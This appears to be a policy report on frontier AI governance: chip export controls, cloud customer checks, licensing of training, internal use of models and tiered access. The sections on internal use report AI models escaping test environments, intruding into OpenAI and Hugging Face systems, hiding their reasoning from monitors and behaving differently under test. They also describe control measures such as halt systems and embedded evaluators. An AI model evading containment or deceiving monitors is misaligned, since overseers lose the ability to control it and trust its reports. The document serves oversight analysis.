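The November rule has already changed how suppliers behave. Earlier that month, Downing reported that Nvidia had given its cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese business. After the rule came out, sellers told cloud companies they would supply no chips if any capacity went to Chinese firms, according to CNBC reporting cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). This is much stricter than the rule, which permits rentals below the threshold and licensed ones above it. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business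 that the rule had delayed or cancelled by early December. It is too soon to see an effect on Chinese models, because the current ones were trained before the rule took effect.

### Objections to chip controls

Critics say that controls speed up development of domestic substitutes. A Chinese company that can't get Nvidia chips has to buy Huawei's and adapt its software to them, and the purchases help pay for Huawei's next generation of chips. As one sign of this, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). By publishing its code, DeepSeek also made it easier for other companies to switch.

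Defenders of controls reply that Huawei is limited by manufacturing rather than demand, and that the controls on equipment make it harder for the company to produce more and better chips. Running a finished model is also less demanding than training a new one, so DeepSeek's experience doesn't show that Huawei chips can replace Nvidia's for frontier training. The Horinger estimate supports the defenders for now. Over a decade the critics may well be right, and China would no longer have reason to fear an American embargo if it had a full domestic supply. The controls are therefore better suited to gaining a few years than to keeping a country out of frontier AI permanently.

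The controls also reduce American companies' sales. In September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the defence bill's chip provisions (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Other industries could suffer if China retaliates, and its commerce ministry warned of countermeasures over the November rule (EconoTimes, 2026, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*).

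The $12.58 billion overstates the loss to chip makers because some sales have only been delayed and others may be replaced by sales to other customers. While supply is tight, a ban mostly changes who gets the chips, but if supply catches up with demand, chip makers will lose sales. American voters seem willing to accept some cost. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) describes a survey in which 57% supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them.

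A more basic limitation is that chip rules cannot recall weights that a company has already published. Kimi K3.1 Pro remains available to anyone who downloaded it, no matter how few chips Moonshot gets next year. Controls can still limit how many copies a restricted company runs, and the November rule is expressly meant to restrict running models as well as training them. Such limits may hinder a government that wants thousands of AI agents working at once, but they do little to stop a criminal who needs only one rented server.

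The current controls also restrict developers by nationality, regardless of how safely they work. An American company can buy as many chips as it can afford, whatever it plans to train. The controls may keep a dangerous capability out of some countries for a time, but they don't stop the companies most likely to develop it first. Governments could use the same dependence on chips in other ways, such as offering chips to countries that join a safety agreement.

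### What customer checks could add

Cloud providers can track computing use that customs officers can't see. They could verify customers' identities before renting out large amounts of computing power, as banks must before moving customers' money. A provider would identify the company and its ultimate owners, record how much computing each customer uses, and report or refuse customers who exceed a set amount. It could also stop a customer partway through a training run, which a government can't do once it has allowed a chip to leave the country.

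US rules already require parts of this. Exporters selling H200-class chips to China must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and several other countries, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. They must also verify customer checks, physical security and limits on transferring model weights. The November rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. These duties exist to control exports, so they concern customers with ties to particular countries.

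Wider checks could cover every large customer, including those renting inside the United States, where a Chinese company can currently use a local data centre without anything being exported. They could also reveal when a company splits its work among several providers, but only if someone combines the providers' records, because no single provider would see the total. Checking who owns each customer would help identify shell companies, although a determined buyer can find a local partner to sign the contract.

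Heavy use of tightly connected chips over several weeks suggests to a cloud provider that a customer is training a model, but it doesn't reveal whether the model is for weather forecasting or for hacking. Closer inspection would tell the provider more, but it could expose data and methods that customers have good reasons to keep private. Checks by cloud providers also don't cover developers that own their chips, as several of the largest do. To govern what the largest developers train, a government would have to regulate training directly. And if the checks applied only above a level of computing use high enough to exempt ordinary businesses, they would miss most people who misuse downloaded models.

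## Should training a powerful model require permission?

In December 2026, a company in the United States or the European Union can train a frontier model without asking anyone's permission. It may have to tell officials about the model and publish a safety plan, and officials can punish it for breaking the rules.

### From notification to prohibition

The least strict rules on training only require a developer to notify a government that it is training, or has trained, a certain kind of model. Stricter rules require the developer to publish a safety plan and follow it. Still stricter rules require an outside auditor to check whether the developer followed its plan or, in a more demanding audit, whether the plan is good enough.

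Under all these rules, the developer can go ahead unless somebody stops it. If a licence is required, the developer has to wait until an official approves. A licence may be required to release a finished model or to train one in the first place, before there are any weights to steal or leak. Under a prohibition, the developer cannot apply for permission at all.

The ladder ranks rules by how much power the state has over the decision, which doesn't always match how much they cost. A demanding audit can cost more than a licence that officials grant to everyone who fills in the form.

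### How a licence would work

Much of today's debate goes back to the 2023 white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. Anderljung and colleagues argued that three problems make frontier models hard to regulate after release: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards are hard to make reliable, and abilities spread quickly. They thought licensing was justified only if evidence pointed to large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate. They also thought it might be excessive for the models of the time.

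The white paper compared a licence to release a model with the approval a drug needs before anyone can sell it. Precedents for a licence to develop are rarer, but experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, pass security checks and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues thought development licences could be useful because someone could steal a model before its release, and staff and testers may already be using it.

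*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how separate licences could cover the data centre, the training run and the release. In its example, Microsoft would get approval for a data centre, and OpenAI would apply to train a model there, then apply again before offering the model to customers.

To train a model, an applicant would mainly have to show that it could keep the model secure. It would describe who could access the weights, how it would detect a disloyal employee and what protections the hardware had. It would also submit a risk assessment and a schedule of tests during training. To release the model, it would submit the test results and show that it had dealt with any problems they revealed.

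An agency would then judge the application. Smith suggests the Commerce Department, which already handles export controls, or the Energy Department, which has national laboratories and experience with nuclear secrets. A new agency could also do it. A 2025 Senate bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models and report on options that include licensing, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Any of these agencies would have to hire machine-learning experts, who mostly work at universities or for the companies the agency would regulate.

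Approval would come with conditions. The developer might have to watch how people use the model, repeat the tests when it adds features, and report accidents. If it broke the conditions, the agency could suspend or revoke the licence, as financial regulators can with banks. Revoking a licence would stop a training run or shut down a hosted model but would not recall published weights.

### Which models and developers should a rule cover?

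Developers know roughly how much computation they will use before they start training, which is an advantage of a compute threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

More efficient training can bring a model below either threshold without making it less capable. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. By that rule, a model with 400 billion parameters and 45 trillion tokens would need about 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations, just enough for SB 53 to cover it. If the computation needed for the same performance fell 2.8-fold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, another developer could train an equally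 capable model a year later with 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the Californian threshold. After three years, it would take 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold too.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that OpenAI's small o3-mini model matched the company's full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out, though it probably took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Such models also do better when they spend more computation on each answer, which a training threshold does not count.

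Deciding which computation to count is also difficult. Developers often train models on text that another model has written, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the computation used to write it should count. The preamble to the EU Act includes it. SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications but doesn't mention generated data. The same model could therefore exceed the threshold in the EU but not in California, even if the two thresholds were equal.

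A rule could instead apply once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as building cyberattacks by itself. Such a rule would target something closer to what regulators care about, but the ability may only become clear during or after training, which is too late for a licence to train. The rule would also give developers a reason not to test for such abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the public depends heavily on these developers to find out what their models can do.

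Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the largest developers as companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending changes more slowly than training methods, and generalist officials can follow it more easily. The approach also covers dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a company failing to guard a secret training method. They compare this with banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

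A $1 billion spending trigger could miss a company whose model is about as capable as the best models from last spring, because followers spend far less than leaders. That would be acceptable if the rule was meant to catch new dangers when they first appear, since the biggest spenders usually encounter them first. A rule meant to keep a known ability out of circulation would need some way to reach smaller developers. The EU Act does this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it.

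### Current laws and bills

| Law or bill | What brings a developer under it | Strictest rung | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Notification, with required testing and risk reduction | In force |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require yearly revenue above $500 million | Published safety plan | In force since January 2026 |
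| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar to SB 53 | Published safety plan | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties by revenue and AI spending | Audit, with emergency power to suspend | Bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Listed abilities | Prohibition | Bill |

The EU Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which is much like revoking a licence, though developers don't need a licence under the Act.

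SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, but no official has to approve the plan. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would also have imposed a legal duty to take reasonable care against mass casualties or damage above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than SB 53, but amendments brought it close to SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 normally gives them 15 days.

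The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would cover three sizes of developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report when releasing it and notify the government of serious incidents. "Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to register, publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. For "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department would report at least every six months on whether their precautions were adequate.

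A large developer would need a current registration statement on file to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model. This resembles a licence to train, but the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and officials could not reject it because the model seems dangerous. The bill requires licences for assessors but not for models.

The bill comes closest to licensing in its emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one of several listed causes. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days with renewals. The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.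 It would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with the developer, so it wouldn't apply to an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights.

The FRONTIER Act combines Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach with the one they criticise, because its spending tiers apply only to developers that have crossed the compute threshold. A company could spend $20 billion on models that each used slightly less than 10²⁶ operations and have no obligations under the Act. A well-funded start-up with no product to sell would never count as "large". The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so it could exempt models that had become ordinary but could not cover efficient ones that fell below the thresholds.

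Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on keeping models contained after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and the FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover, though the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether it would affect existing laws.

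The strictest bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would permanently ban such systems, ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place. The abilities it would outlaw include subverting shutdown commands, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the bill's backers call the "corporate death penalty", Stoll reports in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death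 Penalty’*.

The ban depends on tested abilities, so it has the problems of any capability trigger. A court could also read "a broad range" in the ban's definition to include products on sale today, because current models already match skilled people at many tasks in software and mathematics. The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and nobody can test every possible modification. The pause might matter more than the ban, since it would leave a new regulator to decide what could restart. Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September. Both this bill and the FRONTIER Act lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

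### The case for permission

The main argument for requiring permission is that some mistakes can't be undone. A company can pay for damage after an accident, if it has the money, but it can't take back stolen or published weights. Governments have often waited for a disaster before acting. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which the United States created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

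A licence also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under notification, officials have to find any problems themselves, usually with less information and fewer staff than the company has. Licensing may help careful developers too, because a company that spends three extra months on testing can lose customers to one that doesn't, unless both have to pass the same review.

These arguments are stronger than they were in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues wanted evidence of possible large-scale harm before licensing. For hacking, that evidence arguably now exists, because even open-weight models can build cyberattacks.

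### Objections and replies

The companies that need licences might end up controlling the licensing system, because they have most of the expertise and benefit from requirements that new rivals can't meet. Anderljung and colleagues suggest involving independent experts and a wide range of interest groups, and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. But waiting periods may put off the few specialists an agency could hire. Milder rules are also open to company influence. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would hire their own assessors, and people could sue an assessor over a catastrophe it had failed to foresee only if its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

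Another objection is that review takes too long. A three-month review could use up most of an American company's lead over foreign open-weight developers, who would not have to wait for a licence. An agency could save time by licensing the developer once and checking each model against the agreed conditions, or by setting fixed deadlines. A licence to release could also bind foreign companies that sell in the country, as the EU Act does. But none of this would stop a foreign laboratory from training a model at home and publishing its weights, so a licence works best alongside chip controls or an agreement with the laboratory's country.

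A harder problem is the weak evidence for deciding whether to approve a model. Smith wrote in 2024 that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and models have since become better at distinguishing tests from real use. An agency that approves a model based on unreliable tests may falsely reassure people. The FRONTIER Act would have assessors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which requires probabilities that nobody can currently estimate well.

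Supporters of regulation answer that the rules can produce better evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan think producing it is the main task of frontier regulation for now, which is a reason to start with reports and audits. Licensing supporters can also point out that some conditions don't depend on predicting what a model will do. An inspector doesn't need to know how capable a model will become to check whether its developer has protected the weights and separated the training computers from the internet. A licence to train could rely mostly on such checks, so weak evidence is a much stronger objection to requiring a licence to release, which has to rely on tests of the model.

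Licensing could also harm small developers, who can't afford lawyers or wait months for approval. High thresholds exempt most of them, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organisations that do need a licence. Companies that adapt someone else's model may be the most exposed. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so a start-up that fine-tuned an open model above the threshold might count as having trained a frontier model. The Act would give it only the lightest duties, but under a full licensing system with the same definition it might have to wait for approval. Lawmakers could avoid this by counting only the computation that a company adds itself.

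### Would American courts allow it?

In the United States, a licensing law could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, meaning rules that stop speech before it happens. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output counts as speech.

The closest case is from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program abroad. A federal appeals court sided with him because programmers use source code to exchange ideas, but the ruling never became binding precedent. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not weights, which are closer to instructions for a machine. They also expect it to protect text that people produce with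 a model.

On this reasoning, a licence to train should be easier to defend than a licence to publish or offer a model. It restricts running a large number of chips but leaves the developer free to describe its methods. A rule that kept AI research secret would be much harder to defend. In 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, the test was whether publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

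If courts did treat models as speech, licensing could still survive. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts look for: clear standards, quick decisions, a right to go to court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A law that depends on the content of a model's output, such as instructions for a biological weapon, must also be narrowly drawn and serve a compelling interest. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld such a restriction, a ban on training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful skills, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think judges would accept a rule against biological weapons more readily than one based on loss of control, which may seem too speculative. Scher has co-written a proposal for halting dangerous AI development, so a reader might discount their optimism about licensing a little.

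The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders meet some of these standards better than others. The Secretary would have to explain each order, hold a hearing within 30 days if the developer asked for one, and carry the burden of proof at the hearing. But until a final order replaced the provisional one, the developer could not ask a court to review the facts behind it and could only argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. If a model counts as speech, suspending it for up to 45 days without ordinary court review would be one of the easier parts of the law to challenge.

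The president probably can't create a licensing system without Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers, but Mark and Scher argue that this law exists to secure supplies for defence and can't be used to ban the release of a model. Export control law lets the government restrict foreign access to particular models, as it did in June 2026, but doesn't give it general power over domestic training.

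Even with a new law, writing the rules takes time. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days, and another review of up to 90 days. These steps can take up to 240 days in total, not counting the time to draft the rules and answer the comments, and a complex rule could take months longer. Open-weight models can match a new capability in less time than that. Congress can waive some of these steps, and a short deadline in the law may have the same effect. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main regulations. Most of the duties on large developers would start a year after the bill became law, but the power to issue emergency orders would be available immediately.

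## What rules apply to models used only inside a company?

Safety reports and outside tests normally come with a release, so a company can use a powerful model internally for months without many of the usual checks. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it was heavily using an unreleased model called Model 2 for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model does long tasks by itself. It had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A rule triggered by public release would not cover Model 2, however capable it was.

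A model can cause harm even if only the company that built it uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives examples such as a model that starts running unauthorized copies of itself inside the company, and one that tampers with its successor's training. Private use also gives the company an advantage. In November, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof, produced by an unreleased version of Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. If such a model also speeds up work on the next one, outsiders can't judge the company's lead from the products it sells.

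Research use can even be riskier than public use. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese article about a document OpenAI published in November, gives the company's reasons. Models in research haven't finished the safety training and reviews required for release. Researchers also run them on a larger scale than the public does, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. During training, models take huge numbers of actions that no human checks individually.

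### Escapes and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face. OpenAI traced most of the activity to an internal research model that it had not planned to release and that was about as large as its GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the safety group Redwood Research published their own investigations.

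Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

OpenAI also ran into trouble when it gave some employees a model trained for long tasks. According to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed during ordinary use in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring around those failures, and restored limited access. The failures are a good argument for a period of internal use before release, but they also mean that passing the earlier tests hadn't made the model safe for staff.

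OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for itself whether to pause training. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the July intrusion and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Anthropic had just said that its own most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

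The new safeguards did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent barriers to internet access.

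### How OpenAI controls internal use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training to prevent harmful behaviour. It trains frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for ways to escape the isolation. In internal deployment, a model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Isolation gives less protection at this stage, so the company first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. It then monitors all staff use of the model.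 Release involves further tests, including outside tests for the most capable models, and a public report.

OpenAI also built a central halt system for its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. It would have greatly shortened the September shutdown. But the 35 seconds don't include the time staff spend deciding. In August, OpenAI told staff who received a top-priority alert to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, and a fast agent can do a lot in that time.

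These controls are expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. A company that skips the controls can use that computing power for research instead.

OpenAI is also developing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case as an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

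OpenAI's older rules depended more on release. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capabilities. Only a "Critical" capability required safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release the model. On 7 August, OpenAI judged that Astra might be Critical, but a different model had already broken into Hugging Face by then. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools, whether or not they are rated Critical.

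### What outside assessors can see, publish and stop

A company's own reviewers depend on it for their jobs, and outsiders usually can't see enough to check the reviewers' work. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive details.

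The first results show how much that exception matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason, and withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. METR was allowed to say which conclusions the redactions affected, so readers at least know what they are taking on trust.

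A month later, OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations and narrower access. The evaluator Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms for the other two organisations, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

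| Assessor | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Nearly everything the company's own risk team can | Its conclusions, with sensitive evidence redacted |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, with confidential evidence redacted |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, activity logs and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, with confidential information redacted |
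| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally, and selected alignment tests | Results on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Findings as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Some of the conditions could affect the findings as well as the evidence. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can refuse to confirm something, though Apollo may then disclose the refusal. OpenAI also decides whether Transluce gets any further access it requests. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most here, because the public has no other way to examine those models.

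None of the published terms lets an outsider stop a training run or cut off staff access to a model. Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. That committee oversees OpenAI's safety decisions, so going to it is the most direct way for an outsider to get work halted, but the outsider still has to persuade the committee.

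Critics think the companies have promised more than they delivered. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of the pledge. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and hopes the pilot leads to fuller access. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, though the details aren't settled.

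Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. The criticism about authority is hard to answer, because METR is inside Anthropic by invitation, while a bank can't tell its supervisors to leave. METR's access can still reveal problems that an outside regulator would miss, and a law could later give assessors the right to enter and require the company to respond.

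### Which legal duties cover internal use?

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large developer's published safety plan must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The plan must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

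SB 53 doesn't automatically require a company to report a model's escape from a test environment. Loss of control must be reported if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls must be reported if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An intrusion like the one in July, which began in a hacking test and had no reported injuries, might meet neither definition.

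The EU AI Act mainly covers models that a company places on the market. Its preamble says that the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It is debatable whether this exemption would cover a model that its owner used to write code or training data for a product sold in Europe. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, commit to assessing and reducing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But companies must give regulators a full report on a model only when it goes on the market, so there may never be one for a model used only internally.

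Company policies fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't rely on the compute thresholds in the laws and in places goes further than they do, but OpenAI can rewrite it. OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relies on those thresholds.

The US government has directly restricted internal use once, through its June order covering Anthropic's foreign employees. An American employee could have kept using the same model for the same work. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its emergency power to suspend internal use would be better suited than that order to a model that keeps escaping.

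### Should the strongest models stay inside?

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November, many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful models could be released safely. The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading version of it. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't check how widespread these fears are, but the incidents both companies disclosed make the fears credible.

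Some people want companies to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want companies to stop training new ones. Keeping a model internal reduces misuse, because criminals can't send it requests and rivals can't distil its answers. It also gives researchers more time to find the model's faults before millions of people depend on it.

Withholding a model from release does much less to prevent loss of control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training. The July intrusion supports this, since OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible. If a model is too dangerous to contain, the developer has to limit what the model can do during training and staff use, or stop running it.

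An internal-only policy would also leave outside defenders unprepared. Selected defenders had a head start of about five months with Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had kept that model entirely to itself, a competitor's open release could have given attackers and defenders the capability on the same day.

The company that owns the model would benefit first. It could use the model to improve its products, make discoveries and build the next model, while everyone else used something weaker. Commey allows for losses under controlled access if the provider is compromised or falls under political control, but sets them at zero in the baseline calculation. That assumption looks too optimistic for a model that only its owner can use, because only that company's staff and security would protect against those losses.

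Mills also describes a compromise in which companies keep the model internal but sell products based on it for business, science and mathematics. A hospital might then benefit from a drug the model helped design, even though it couldn't use the model. This would spread some of the gains, but the company would still choose which problems the model worked on, and its staff would still face the risks of running it.

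## How can a model be offered to some users and not others?

A company can host a model and give some users more access than others, instead of keeping it internal or offering it to everyone. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane called the basic arrangement structured access. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe it as providing capabilities through a controlled interface, as hosted access does. Before structured access, the best-known form of cautious release was staged release. In 2019 OpenAI published progressively larger versions of GPT-2 over several months, eventually giving everyone the same access.

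Tiered access gives different groups of users different capabilities or safeguards, depending on who they are and what they need. Structured access, by contrast, could apply one set of rules to all customers.

### How a tiered system works

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, has had three tiers of access since 6 October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Red Team Access adds penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission) and writing working attacks. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks.

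Applicants first prove who they are. An individual shows a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For individuals, OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

Applicants then explain how they plan to use the model, and the riskier tiers require proof. A penetration-testing firm can point to an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with no such proof can offer a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, certifications for two testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

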